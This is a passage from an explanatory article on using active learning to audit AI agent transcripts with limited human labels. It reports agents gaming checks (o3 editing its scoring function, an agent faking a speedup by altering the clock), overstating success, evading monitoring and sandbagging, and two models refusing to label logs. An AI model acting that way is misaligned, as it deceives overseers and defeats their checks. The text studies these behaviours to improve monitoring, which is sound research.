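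An auditor with a daily budget may therefore face label requests that never stop. The 2010 method of Beygelzimer and colleagues, which keeps no version space, requests at most about 2θν*n* labels on average after *n* transcripts, plus a term that grows more slowly. In the first section's invented day of a million transcripts, the best cut-off makes between 400 and 1,200 mistakes, depending on how well the scores sort the middle band, so ν is between 0.04% and 0.12%. With θ = 2, the bound allows between 1,600 and 4,800 requests a day for as long as the audit runs, but the auditor's budget is 1,000 labels a day.

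A cleverer rule cannot remove the ν²/ε² term in general. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) proves that for every method there is some traffic on which it needs at least about *d*ν²/ε² labels. To see why, suppose that 10% of transcripts are so unclear that reviewers call either 55% or 45% of them violations, and the auditor has to find out which. A wrong choice adds one percentage point to the monitor's error rate, and telling the two possibilities apart with 95% confidence takes about 270 labels from the group. If the two possible rates are instead 50.5% and 49.5%, a wrong choice adds only a tenth of a point, but telling them apart takes about 27,000 labels.

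An active rule can take all those labels from the unclear group. Only one in ten randomly sampled transcripts is unclear, so random sampling needs ten times as many labels. But the active rule cannot make each verdict more informative, so cutting excess error tenfold takes a hundred times as many labels under either method.

Reviewers' mistakes count towards ν, since even a perfect monitor disagrees with a mistaken label. If safety reviewers were as inconsistent on all traffic as the two annotators described earlier, ν would be at least about 11%. The best possible saving is a factor of about 1/ν, which in that case would be at most about nine.

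A classifier can avoid the lower bound if it is allowed to abstain. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) presents an algorithm that abstains only when the two labels are almost equally likely, and it needs exponentially fewer labels than methods that must always answer. In the example above, an auditor could leave the unclear 10% undecided, or rewrite the policy that makes them unclear, without first collecting 27,000 labels.

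### What a fixed budget buys

An auditor usually knows the number of labels *n* and wants to know what excess error they will buy. Solving the two bounds for ε gives

random sampling: ε ≈ √(ν*d*/*n*) + *d*/*n*

disagreement-based rule: ε ≈ ν√(θ*d*/*n*) + exp(−*n*/(θ*d*)).

The table applies these formulas to the running example's monthly budget of 30,000 labels. It compares a simple cut-off with a linear separator that uses 100 features, for which θ = 25 is within the range given above. The figures omit all constants and logarithms, so they are useful for comparing the methods but not as forecasts.

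| Monitor | ν | Excess error, random sampling | Excess error, disagreement-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off (*d* = 1, θ = 2) | 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.0008% |
| Cut-off (*d* = 1, θ = 2) | 10% | 0.19% | 0.08% |
| 100 features (*d* = 100, θ = 25) | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| 100 features (*d* = 100, θ = 25) | 10% | 2.2% | 2.9% |

The higher value of ν could not occur on all of the invented day's traffic, because a monitor that never flags anything is wrong only 0.2% of the time there. It could occur if the auditor applied the rule to a shortlist, such as the 3,000 transcripts a day in the high and middle bands.

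With the low ν, the rule's advantage is large. For the 100-feature monitor, the audit is worthwhile only with the rule, because random sampling's excess error of 0.5% is worse than never flagging anything. In the last row the advantage is gone, since θν is 2.5 and the rule's bound is weaker than random sampling's. The rule itself need not do worse there. Hanneke notes that A² and the method of Dasgupta and colleagues have both been proven never to do significantly worse than random sampling. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) gives a similar assurance for NeuralCAL, a version of CAL for neural networks.

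The second term in the rule's formula matters when the budget is small. With one day's 1,000 labels, the 100-feature monitor has *n*/(θ*d*) = 0.4, and the term is 67%. The theoretical guarantee is not useful until the auditor has collected several times θ*d* labels, or several times 2,500 in this case.

### The worst possible traffic

All these figures assume a known θ, which depends on the traffic. Hanneke and Yang instead asked how many labels an auditor needs if the traffic could be anything. Their answer depends on what they call the star number. Suppose that for each transcript in a set, an alternative classifier differs from the starting classifier on that transcript and on no other in the set. The star number is the size of the largest set for which this is possible. To confirm that the starting classifier is right, the auditor has to check every transcript in the set, because a label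 on one gives no information about the others.

For cut-offs, the star number is 2, since only the transcript just above the cut-off or the one just below it can change sides without any other transcript changing too. If a monitor instead flags every score within a band, such as 0.40 to 0.45, the star number is infinite, because bands can be narrow enough for any number of transcripts to each have their own. If every band had to cover at least 1% of the score range, the star number would be between 200 and 202. Linear separators with two or more features also have an infinite star number.

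Without noise, if the star number is finite, the number of labels needed grows only with log(1/ε), whatever the traffic. If it is infinite, then for some traffic every method needs about 1/ε labels, hardly fewer than random sampling. Hanneke and Yang also show that the star number equals the largest value θ can take under any traffic. The modest θ of linear separators on an evenly covered sphere therefore depends on that even coverage, and an auditor with other traffic cannot count on it.

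More recently, Sharma proved that, without noise, learning a linear separator with *d* features takes only about *d* log³*d* · log(*d*/ε) labels if the traffic meets two conditions: no plane through the origin contains a positive share of transcripts, and every direction or its opposite has some transcripts close to it. The method works out which imaginary transcript would be most informative, then searches the log for a real one close to it. This search may take a very long time. For any limit set in advance on the number of transcripts, such as a log that gains a million a day, some traffic with three or more features meets both conditions and still requires about 1/ε labels.

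Noise changes the comparison between easy and hard classes. Hanneke and Yang found a strategy that needs about *d*ν²/ε² labels for every class with a finite *d*, as long as ν is at least √ε and the best possible classifier is among the candidates. It groups similar transcripts and has people label several from the same group until a majority emerges, but limits the number of labels used on groups where opinion is evenly split. Whether the second condition was necessary remained open for a decade, until Hanneke (2025) showed in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning* that it was not. The leading term of the paper's algorithm does not contain θ, so every class gains by a factor proportional to ν. In the last row of the table, the leading term would fall from 2.9% to about 0.6%, compared with 2.2% for random sampling. The proof does not cover the older rules, so an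 auditor would have to use the new algorithm to get this reduction.

Even the bounds that contain θ may be too pessimistic for a particular audit. Katz-Samuels, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Improved Algorithms for Agnostic Pool-based Active Classification* that only worst-case lower bounds justify θ, so other methods may need fewer labels on easier problems.

### Mistakes on transcripts nobody reads

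The bounds so far concern the classifier that the auditor has at the end. In a running audit, the labels that the rule infers along the way matter too, because each mistake among them could be a missed violation. Huang, Salgia and Zhao (2019), in *Disagreement-based Active Learning in Online Settings*, count both the requests and the mistakes over a stream of *T* transcripts. On average, their algorithm makes less than half a mistake more than the best classifier over the whole stream, however long it is. Ignoring logarithms, the number of labels is about

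*d* · *T*^((2 − 2α)/(2 − α)),

where α runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when transcripts that resemble coin flips are rarer. At α = 1 only logarithms of *T* remain. At α = 1/2 the exponent is 2/3, so a million transcripts need about 10,000 labels for each unit of *d*. As α approaches 0, people have to read nearly everything. Huang and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors.

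*Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos et al., 2025; presented at AISTATS 2026) studies the same trade-off for systems built on language models. The system converts each incoming text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning as a point in space. It then either asks a human expert for the label or guesses, and it gets no feedback on its guesses. For each label, the paper's main algorithm, the Conservative Hull-based Classifier, draws the smallest convex shape around all the points the expert has given that label. It gives any new point inside a shape that shape's label and asks the expert about any point outside all the shapes. If the true categories are convex and the expert makes no mistakes, every label the algorithm assigns is correct. Réveillard and colleagues describe the algorithm as an efficient approximation of CAL.

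With one-dimensional embeddings and *N* categories, the expected number of calls after *T* texts is at most 2*N* ln(*T* + 1), and no algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor. For two categories and a million texts, this bound is about 55 calls, twice as many as CAL needed in the cut-off example. The number is higher because the hull method does not use the fact that every text scoring above a violation is also a violation, so it also calls the expert for each new highest or lowest score.

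In *d* dimensions, the number of calls to the expert grows like log^*d* *T*. Random points enclose almost no volume until their number is exponential in the dimension, so until then the expert has to label almost everything. The embeddings in the paper's experiments have between 784 and 4,096 dimensions, so no operator will ever have enough transcripts for the conservative method to start saving labels.

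The paper therefore adds a riskier version, which guesses when a point is much closer to one shape than to any other, with a tunable threshold for "much closer". It was tested on questions from the website Quora, sorted into 1,103 groups that a single answer could cover. A correct guess scored +1, a call to the expert −1 and a wrong guess −10. With the best threshold for each method, the riskier version did better than three alternatives, including one that called the expert whenever its own confidence was low. The best thresholds were high, which means that the system guessed often. No theorem limits how many of those guesses will be wrong.

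The assumption that categories are convex is also unlikely to hold in transcript auditing. If "violation" and "no violation" are both convex and together fill the whole space, the boundary between them must be flat. A safety policy that bans both data theft and threats of violence is unlikely to have a flat boundary. An auditor could use a separate category for each kind of violation, but would then need examples of each.

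### The conditions in one place

The savings depend on four conditions, and an auditor can check some of them much more easily than others.

| Condition | Why the proofs need it | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| The correct labelling stays fixed | Old labels go on ruling out classifiers | Only by having people relabel old kinds of transcript |
| Transcripts are independent draws from one mix | Labelled transcripts must represent the unread ones | Largely, without any labels |
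| Some candidate classifier is good, so ν is small | ν sets the size of the ν²/ε² term | Only with randomly chosen labels |
| θ is finite and not too large | θ multiplies the number of labels | Partly, if the classifiers are simple |

Repeated runs of one task make transcripts in the live stream dependent on each other, but an auditor can get independent transcripts by drawing them at random from a stored log. The guarantee then covers only that log, not next month's traffic. Independence matters most when someone else controls the order of the transcripts. Réveillard and colleagues point out that an adversary who chooses the cases can keep placing them near the boundary, so that any algorithm either consults the expert almost every time or keeps making mistakes.

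Checking the third condition can take many labels. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues note that the number needed to estimate ν accurately enough is inversely proportional to ν. If ν is 0.1%, that is on the order of 1,000 labels, a full day's budget in the running example. Their algorithm avoids this problem by tracking how fast the version space shrinks. If the shrinking slows, even the best classifier must be making mistakes, so the algorithm can put a lower limit on ν. It guarantees an error rate of at most (1 + ε)ν, and its label bound grows with θ²/ε² but does not depend on ν.

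Hanneke notes that unlabelled transcripts are enough to estimate what share of traffic lies in the disagreement region, so an auditor can check the condition on θ by seeing whether that share keeps halving. But nobody can compute the region itself for a large neural network. Even if the share keeps halving, the other conditions may not hold. In the earlier cut-off example, the region kept shrinking after a reviewer mislabelled one transcript, but around the wrong cut-off.

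## What happens to the saving when violations are rare?

When violations are rare, auditors using a disagreement-based rule may have to label every transcript until they find the first violation. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, that takes about 10,000 labels on average, as many as random sampling needs. The saving begins only after that, so auditors looking for rare violations usually start by finding a few examples another way.

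### The cost of finding the first violation

Suppose an auditor sorts transcripts by how much data the agent sent outside the company. Small transfers are routine and very large ones are backups, but transfers within one narrow band are thefts. The auditor knows that there is a single band but not where it lies, so the candidate classifiers are all the possible bands. If the true band holds a share *w* of traffic, then by Hanneke's calculation

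θ = max(1/*w*, 4).

The 4 comes from the band's two edges, each of which behaves like a cut-off, with a θ of 2. The 1/*w* comes from candidate bands far from the true one. A very narrow band elsewhere flags almost nothing, so it differs from the true band on barely more than a share *w* of traffic. Such bands can lie anywhere, and together they flag every transcript. At a radius just above *w*, the disagreement region therefore covers all traffic, and dividing its size by the radius gives about 1/*w*. If 1 transcript in 10,000 is a theft, θ is about 10,000.

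Each "no violation" label rules out only the bands that contain that transcript. Narrower bands still fit between the labelled transcripts, so CAL requests a label for every new transcript. Finding the first theft takes 10,000 labels on average, or ten days at 1,000 labels a day, and there is a 5% chance of finding none in 30,000.

Once CAL finds a theft, it discards every band that does not contain that theft. The remaining bands must end before the nearest labelled non-violation on each side, so the disagreement region shrinks from all traffic to about 3 transcripts in 10,000. CAL then needs only about 20 more labels to process the rest of a million transcripts. Random sampling would need about 400,000 labels to narrow the disagreement region to a tenth of the band's width. CAL still saves a great many labels if the auditor wants to map the band precisely and can supply the first 10,000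 labels.

Rarity does not have this effect on every set of classifiers. For cut-offs on a suspicion score, θ is 2 however few transcripts lie above the cut-off, because violations can only be at the top of the ranking. Until CAL finds a violation, it requests a label only when a transcript scores higher than all earlier ones. If the first violation arrived after about 10,000 transcripts, CAL would have requested labels for only about ten of them. However, this requires a score that ranks every violation above every harmless transcript, and an auditor with such a score would have little need for the audit.

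More flexible classifiers reduce the saving further. Suppose thefts could occupy two bands instead of one. After finding a theft in the first band, the auditor cannot rule out a second narrow band, so CAL keeps requesting nearly every label until it finds one. If there is no second band, it never stops. The sudden drop in requests in the first example depended on knowing that thefts occupied only one band.

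### When mistaken labels outnumber violations

Suppose that 0.1% of transcripts are violations and that reviewers wrongly label 1% of harmless transcripts as violations. Among 100,000 random transcripts, there are 100 real violations and 999 harmless transcripts labelled "violation", so about ten in eleven "violation" labels are wrong. In the theft example, the first "violation" label would probably be a mistake, and the original CAL would then discard the true band.

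Noise-tolerant rules avoid that error but need many labels. The mistaken labels put ν at about 1%. A monitor that never flags anything has an excess error of only 0.1 percentage points, so a useful monitor needs a much smaller excess error. With a target of 0.01 points, the factor ν²/ε² in the noisy bound is 100², or 10,000. Without constants and logarithms, the rule's bound is about 20,000 labels for a cut-off, compared with a million for random sampling. For a single band, θ is 1,000 and *d* is 2, so the bound is 20 million labels for the rule and 2 million for random sampling. The rule's bound is θν times random sampling's. For a band, θν is about ν/*w*, so the rule's bound is lower only if mistaken labels are rarer than violations.

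This bound allows for the worst possible pattern of mistakes. Hanneke proved that a modified version of Dasgupta and colleagues' method needs about θ*d* · log²(1/ε) labels if reviewers make mistakes at random, so that every harmless transcript has the same 1% chance of a wrong label. Again ignoring constants, this reduces the figure for a band from 20 million labels to about 170,000.

Random slips also take few extra labels to correct. If a second person independently reads every transcript the first called a violation, the audit needs about 1% more labels, and false violations per 100,000 transcripts fall from 999 to about 10. A second reading does not help if reviewers share a misunderstanding, such as mistaking the same kind of approved transfer for theft.

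### False alarms from a good monitor

A monitor can narrow an auditor's search, but when violations are rare, even a good monitor raises mostly false alarms. The table shows the results of running a million transcripts through a monitor that catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of harmless transcripts. The 2% base rate in the first row is realistic for some behaviours. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions and found severe cases of agents overstating their success in about 2% of them, and of agents evading monitoring in another 2% or so.

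| Base rate | Violations | Real violations flagged | False alarms | Share of alerts that are violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20,000 | 16,000 | 49,000 | 25% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 800 | 49,950 | 1.6% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 80 | 49,995 | 0.16% |

At a base rate of 0.1%, an auditor who labels 1,000 random alerts finds about 16 violations, compared with about one in a random sample of all traffic. The other 784 flagged violations remain unread. For all 800 to fit into a budget of 1,000 labels, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.02%. The OpenAI monitor described earlier raised at most one moderate-severity alert per 10,000 trajectories, so its false-positive rate must be hundreds of times lower than 5%. Tests at 5% do not show how many violations a monitor catches at a rate that low.

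The figures of 80% and 5% are close to those in published tests on agent transcripts. METR (2025) built the MALT dataset from 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on software and research tasks, and people reviewed 2,690 of them. METR then used language models as monitors to detect reward hacking (exploiting the way a task is set or scored) and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). At a 5% false-positive rate, which METR thought its staff could handle during an evaluation, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

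Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, reran these tests in October 2026 with two of METR's original monitors (GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano) and three newer ones (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash). Two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label the logs. They kept their prompt close to METR's so the results would be comparable. At the same 5% false-positive rate, the strongest monitors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging.

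A year of progress had therefore made little difference to how well monitors detect sandbagging. One likely reason is that reward hacking usually leaves evidence in the agent's code, whereas deliberate underperformance can look like ordinary failure. In one of Hall and Thompson's examples of reward hacking, OpenAI's o3 edited the function that scored its code so that every submission would pass, and every monitor caught it. METR suspects that some sandbagging is impossible to detect from a transcript.

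Hall and Thompson concluded that the models they tested were not a feasible way to catch nearly every case, because catching more cases also brings more false alarms. They did find the models extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. At a base rate of 0.1%, that estimate requires a very exact measurement of the false-positive rate. If the false-positive rate were 5.1% instead of 5%, the monitor would raise 999 more false alarms per million transcripts, which is more than the 800 real violations it flags.

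METR warns that MALT cannot supply a base rate, because its staff went looking for misbehaviour. MALT also shows that labelling errors can easily outnumber rare examples. METR estimates that 6% of the 8,229 transcripts it presumed harmless without review are mislabelled. That is nearly 500 transcripts, almost five times the 103 cases of reward hacking it found in unprompted runs.

### Starting with known examples

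An auditor who begins with a known violation can skip most of the initial labelling. In the single-band example, CAL would then need fewer than 40 labels on average to process a million transcripts, instead of about 10,000.

Experiments on legal document review show the same effect. In a lawsuit, each side may have to search hundreds of thousands of documents for the few that are relevant. Cormack and Grossman (2014), in *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, simulated eight such searches. In one of them, only 0.25% of 723,537 documents were relevant. When that search began with 1,000 documents from a simple keyword query, reviewers had to read 6,000 documents to find 75% of the relevant ones. When it began with 1,000 random documents, they had to read 637,000. The random set contained only two relevant documents, too few to train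 the classifier well, while a typical set of 1,000 keyword matches would have contained about 34. In the other seven searches, a random start added at most 4,000 documents to the reading, even though only 0.34% of the documents were relevant in one of them.

A year later, *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2015) presented a version that could start from a short query, a description of the topic or a single relevant document.

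Auditors of AI transcripts can search for their first examples in similar ways. METR looked for unusually high scores and for words such as "cheating", "exploit" and "hack", and people reviewed every case of reward hacking before it entered the dataset. Several kinds of search were useful because METR's monitors missed a few obvious cases that other methods found. In one run, an agent altered the clock so that its program appeared to run 1,000 times faster, and a monitor based on o4-mini gave the transcript a suspicion score of 0.

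Searching with a language model takes more preparation. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the researchers gave Claude Fable a description of each behaviour and some annotated transcripts containing it, and the model wrote a detailed rubric. They tested the rubric on 100 random sessions, checked the cases it flagged as severe and revised it over several rounds. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then re-examined the severe cases sceptically.

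Red-teaming can supply examples of violations that have not yet appeared in real traffic. METR found no severe sandbagging in unprompted runs, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks or underperform in other ways. The model often mentioned these instructions in its reasoning, and METR had another model remove the references. Even so, METR warns that many of the examples are obvious and may not be realistic. A classifier first trained on them may learn to recognise how one model behaves under instruction and miss subtler sabotage.

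A handful of positive examples can be enough to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations instead of its text. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes to detect spam emails and dishonest answers using 1 to 10 positive examples. They compared balanced training sets with sets that had many more negatives, 1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. For the five best probes, the additional negatives raised AUC on average by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positive examples, this gain almost disappeared.

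When violations are rare, an auditor can collect negative examples with almost no labelling. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, there is an 84% chance that 1,750 random transcripts contain no violation, so the auditor could use them as negatives without reading them. It is harder to get more positive examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim had GPT-4o-mini write additional spam, and doubling the number of positives with these emails helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Performance fell when they increased the number ten- or twentyfold, probably because the probes began to learn the style of the generated emails.

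When a probe ranks most violations near the top, the auditor's problem is closer to the easy case of a single cut-off. But spam is a simple concept for a modern model, and the benefit of the additional negatives did not clearly carry over to new material. On spam text messages, the additional negatives raised AUC by 0.012 but reduced the share of spam caught at a 1% false-positive rate by about 3 percentage points.

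### The most suspicious transcripts or the most disputed

Once the auditor has found a few violations, they can label next either the transcripts that look most suspicious or those whose labels are most in dispute. Cormack and Grossman compared similar strategies in their eight legal searches. In the first, reviewers labelled the 1,000 documents most likely to be relevant in each round, and the classifier was retrained on their labels. The paper calls this continuous active learning (CAL), which is unrelated to the CAL rule of Cohn and colleagues. The second strategy used uncertainty sampling, the common substitute for a disagreement-based rule. Reviewers labelled the documents the classifier was least certain about, then stopped training it and worked down its final ranking. The third trained the classifier on random documents.

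The table gives the number of documents, in thousands, that reviewers had to read to find 75% of the relevant ones.

| Search | Relevant documents | Most suspicious | Most uncertain | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 203 | 0.25% | 6 | 6 | 99 |
| 201 | 0.34% | 6 | 7 | 56 |
| A | 0.36% | 11 | 12 | 85 |
| C | 0.48% | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 207 | 1.22% | 11 | 13 | 35 |
| 202 | 1.31% | 11 | 12 | 26 |
| B | 1.52% | 8 | 10 | 20 |
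| D | 3.92% | 18 | 18 | 37 |

Both active strategies easily beat random training, and reading the most suspicious documents first was never worse than reading the most uncertain first (uncertainty sampling). The real difference between those two is larger than the table shows, because Cormack and Grossman used hindsight to choose the ideal moment to stop training for uncertainty sampling and random training. In search 201, uncertainty sampling needed 7,000 documents if training stopped after 5,000, but 237,000 if it stopped after 2,000. Reviewers who always read the most suspicious documents do not have to decide when to stop training.

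These searches measured how quickly reviewers found relevant documents, which corresponds to finding individual violations. They did not test which strategy produces the better monitor. Cormack and Grossman observed informally that uncertain documents were more useful to train on when training stopped well before the end of the review. An auditor who wants to retrain a monitor therefore still has reason to label disputed transcripts.

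Both strategies might overlook one kind of violation entirely. Some lawyers had argued for random training, saying that other methods could exclude certain classes of document. Cormack and Grossman replied that random samples also miss rare kinds. In their example, 1% of a million emails and 1% of 100,000 spreadsheets are relevant. A random sample of 1,100 documents would include on average about ten relevant emails but only one relevant spreadsheet, and quite possibly none, so the classifier might learn to reject all spreadsheets. They found it hard to imagine that this bias would persist if reviewers kept reading the most suspicious documents.

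There is evidence that active learning can keep missing some kinds of rare violation. According to *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2026), Attenberg and Provost observed in 2011 that a learner could fail to query clusters within a rare class if its first examples did not include them, because it already classified them as harmless with high confidence. Overall measures do not show this problem, since a search that finds 75% of relevant documents may have missed a random quarter of them or every relevant spreadsheet. Similarly, an auditor whose first examples all came from a keyword search for data theft could find nearly all the thefts and never label a threat of violence.

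Much of this remains open for newer models. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* notes that most evaluations of active learning on target classes of 1% or less have used earlier ones. The legal searches used a simple linear classifier, whose scores gave every document its own place in the ranking. Language-model monitors may not provide such a ranking. METR asked its monitors for a score from 0 to 10 and found that they rarely used the numbers in between. An auditor with such a monitor would find few uncertain transcripts to label and a large group tied for most suspicious. They would need a second signal, such as a probe, to decide which of the tied transcripts to read first.

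## How large are the savings in experiments?

In most published experiments, choosing which cases to label improves a classifier by only one or two percentage points over random sampling with the same budget. Gains are larger when the cases of interest are rare and nobody has filtered the pool. Most of these experiments draw their training and test data from the same source, so they measure the savings without distribution shift. As of December 2026, no published trial appears to have tested a disagreement-based rule on transcripts from a deployed assistant.

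### Four query rules on TikTok comments

In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect hostility towards immigrants in German comments on political parties' TikTok accounts. They used a language model to filter 277,902 comments down to the 25,974 that concerned immigration, and six crowdworkers labelled 5,000 of those. The 1,200 comments with labels from at least three workers formed the evaluation set. The other 3,800, with one label each, formed the pool that the query rules could choose from.

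Each run began with 30 labels. A rule then selected 50 more comments to label in each of ten rounds, bringing the total to 530. The researchers repeated this ten times on each of four encoders, the pretrained language networks underneath the classifiers. They scored the classifiers by macro F1, which combines how many members of a class a classifier finds with how many of its assignments to that class are correct, and gives the two classes, hostile and other comments, equal weight. The table shows the average over all rounds and encoders.

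| Rule | Comments it selects | Human labels | GPT-5.2 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Those the classifier is least certain about | 0.658 | 0.671 |
| BADGE | A mix of uncertain and varied comments | 0.655 | 0.661 |
| Random | Any | 0.647 | 0.664 |
| BALD | Those on which randomly altered copies of the classifier disagree | 0.644 | 0.655 |
| Core-Set | Those least like the comments already labelled | 0.635 | 0.635 |

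Of the four methods, BALD (Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement) is the closest to a disagreement-based rule, and it did slightly worse than random sampling with both kinds of label. Entropy, a form of uncertainty sampling, did best, but only by about one point. Hakimi and colleagues concluded that none of the four reliably beat random sampling.

Even a small lead in score can mean a large saving in labels, because classifiers improve slowly once they have a few hundred. After the last round, entropy sampling with human labels scored 0.707 on average and random sampling 0.691. Training on all 3,800 human labels gave 0.732. If the score rises steadily with the logarithm of the number of labels, random sampling would have needed about 1,100 labels to match what entropy sampling achieved with 530. With GPT-5.2's labels, the same calculation gives only about 600, so the saving almost disappeared.

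The query rules had little room to improve on random sampling in this pool. The language model had already removed the irrelevant comments, and about 22% of the evaluation comments were hostile, so a random sample would have included plenty of hostile comments. Hakimi and colleagues warn that their result may not apply to unfiltered pools. An auditor who applies a query rule only to a monitor's shortlist is in a similar position, since the monitor has already done much of the selecting.

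### Cheap model labels and the human standard

The 3,800 human labels cost $316, or about 8 cents each. GPT-5.2 labelled all 25,974 comments in the pool for $28, or about a tenth of a cent each, plus $6 for the filtering. On three of the four encoders, classifiers trained on 24,774 of GPT-5.2's labels beat those trained on all the human labels by 2.4 to 4.5 points. On the fourth, those trained on human labels did better by 2.2 points. Labels from Qwen3.5, a model with downloadable weights, gave results close to those from human labels.

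These results depended on how the researchers asked for the labels. They split the definition into two questions, whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrays the group negatively. With a single overall question, GPT-5.2 labelled 30% of the pool hostile instead of 22%. People had also agreed poorly in a pilot that used a single question. An auditor could likewise split a safety policy into separate questions before paying for human or model labels.

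Human labels are still needed despite the success of the model labels, because a classifier's answer counted as correct only if it matched the majority of the crowdworkers. Human labels were also needed to find that GPT-5.2's own labels matched that majority on 84.4% of the 1,200 evaluation comments. The comparison put the human training labels at a disadvantage, since each came from one worker, while the majority vote smoothed out individual mistakes. In a safety audit, where a violation is by definition what a careful human would call one, model labels can train a monitor, but the auditor still needs human labels to test it.

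Overall agreement can also hide large errors on particular topics. Of 51 comments about border control, people called 33% hostile, GPT-5.2 82% and Qwen3.5 88%. Comparing the two models would have revealed few of these errors, because both called most of the comments hostile. Classifiers trained on model labels were also more confident in their errors than those trained on human labels. The share of errors made with confidence above 90% was 2–14% with human labels, 11–30% with GPT-5.2's and 21–39% with Qwen3.5's. Uncertainty sampling would therefore send a reviewer fewer of the errors from classifiers trained on model labels.

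Human verdicts are a useful standard only if reviewers reach them independently. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), which audits automatic detectors of agent behaviour, the reviewer could see the detectors' labels. For 67 of 90 transcripts, the reviewer confirmed all of a transcript's labels in one step, which the paper acknowledges favours agreement. The expert who rechecked 120 of the TikTok comments did not see the crowd's labels and agreed with the majority on 88.3% of the comments.

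### Mistaken labels and false alarms

*Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (Uy, 2026) tested uncertainty sampling under simpler conditions. It used logistic regression on three public datasets, which contained measurements of breast tumours, banknotes and signals from the MAGIC gamma-ray telescope. Each run started with 20 correct labels and ended with 120, and Uy ran 100 repetitions. The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of positive cases and the share of negative cases that the classifier labels correctly.

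With correct labels, uncertainty sampling beat random sampling by 1.77 points on the tumour data, 1.45 on the banknotes and 1.09 on the telescope signals, averaged over the whole run. Uy then introduced labelling mistakes. In one version, every new label had the same chance of being wrong. In the other, mistakes were more common on cases that were hard for a separate model to classify. Uncertainty sampling favours hard cases, so it risks collecting more mistakes in the second version.

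On the tumour data, concentrating the mistakes on hard cases reduced uncertainty sampling's advantage by a further 0.8 to 1.3 points at every average error rate from 2.5% to 20%. The other two datasets showed no clear effect. Averaged over the run, uncertainty sampling kept an advantage on all three datasets even when 30% of labels were wrong. Uy also compared runs with about the same share of wrong labels, and found no sign that mistakes on hard cases did more damage than mistakes spread at random. This suggests that auditors should worry mainly about how many wrong labels the selection rule collects. Uy recommends repeated labelling or expert review for uncertain cases.

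The result on the telescope data matters more for audits. After 120 correct labels, uncertainty sampling had raised balanced accuracy by 1.12 points, but its classifier caught fewer gamma-ray signals at every false-positive rate Uy tested.

| False-positive rate | Change in share of signals caught, compared with random sampling |
|---|---|
| 1% | −3.2 points |
| 2% | −5.2 points |
| 5% | −8.3 points |
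| 10% | −9.2 points |

Both results can be true because balanced accuracy measures a classifier's performance at a single cut-off, while performance at a fixed false-positive rate depends on how well it ranks cases. Labels near the cut-off show where the boundary should be, but they give less information about the order of cases far above it, where an operator who tolerates few false alarms would set the threshold. This explanation is plausible, but Uy's experiment does not establish it.

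Balanced accuracy is a poor guide when violations are rare. Suppose 0.1% of a million transcripts are violations, and retraining a monitor raises the share of violations it catches by 4 points and its false-positive rate by 2 points. Balanced accuracy rises by one point, but the monitor catches 40 more violations and raises 19,980 more false alarms. If the share of violations caught instead fell by as much as it did for the telescope classifier at a 5% false-positive rate, the monitor would miss 83 more of the 1,000 violations and still raise the same 49,950 false alarms. An auditor comparing query rules should therefore set the number of false alarms at what reviewers can handle and count the violations that each rule's monitor catches.

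### How much the set-up matters

Hakimi and colleagues used one dataset, and Uy used one kind of classifier. In *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters*, Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues (2025) show how risky it is to generalise from such small experiments. They simulated active learning in about 4.6 million configurations, combining 92 datasets, 28 implementations of query rules, six batch sizes, three kinds of classifier, and 100 combinations of test split and starting labels for each dataset.

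Only margin-based rules, which label the cases closest to the boundary, ranked above random sampling overall. The better of two versions of query by committee, the practical relative of disagreement-based selection, came a little behind. On most datasets the rules differed by less than 1%. The ranking varied widely between datasets, and some rules with poor overall results did very well on a few. For example, rules that choose varied cases did better than uncertainty sampling on some datasets where each class forms several separate clusters.

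The choice of software affected the results as much as the choice of selection rule. Two implementations of the QUIRE rule produced results that correlated at only 0.445. Two implementations of random sampling ended up selecting the same cases, but their results correlated at only 0.785, probably because they presented the cases to the classifier in a different order. When Gonsior and colleagues drew small random subsets of their configurations, the rankings often contradicted one another. The rankings became reliable only with about 4,000 configurations.

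This helps explain why published comparisons of query rules disagree. It also means that an auditor cannot simply adopt the rule that performed best in someone else's experiment, especially since these datasets had at most 20,000 cases and none of the classifiers was a language model.

### Why the savings are not exponential

If the labels contain no mistakes and some classifier is perfect, theory predicts that disagreement-based selection saves a larger share of the labels random sampling needs as the target error rate falls. For a cut-off on a suspicion score, the simplified bounds give about 9 labels for disagreement-based selection and 100 for random sampling at an error rate of 1%, compared with 18 and 10,000 at 0.01%.

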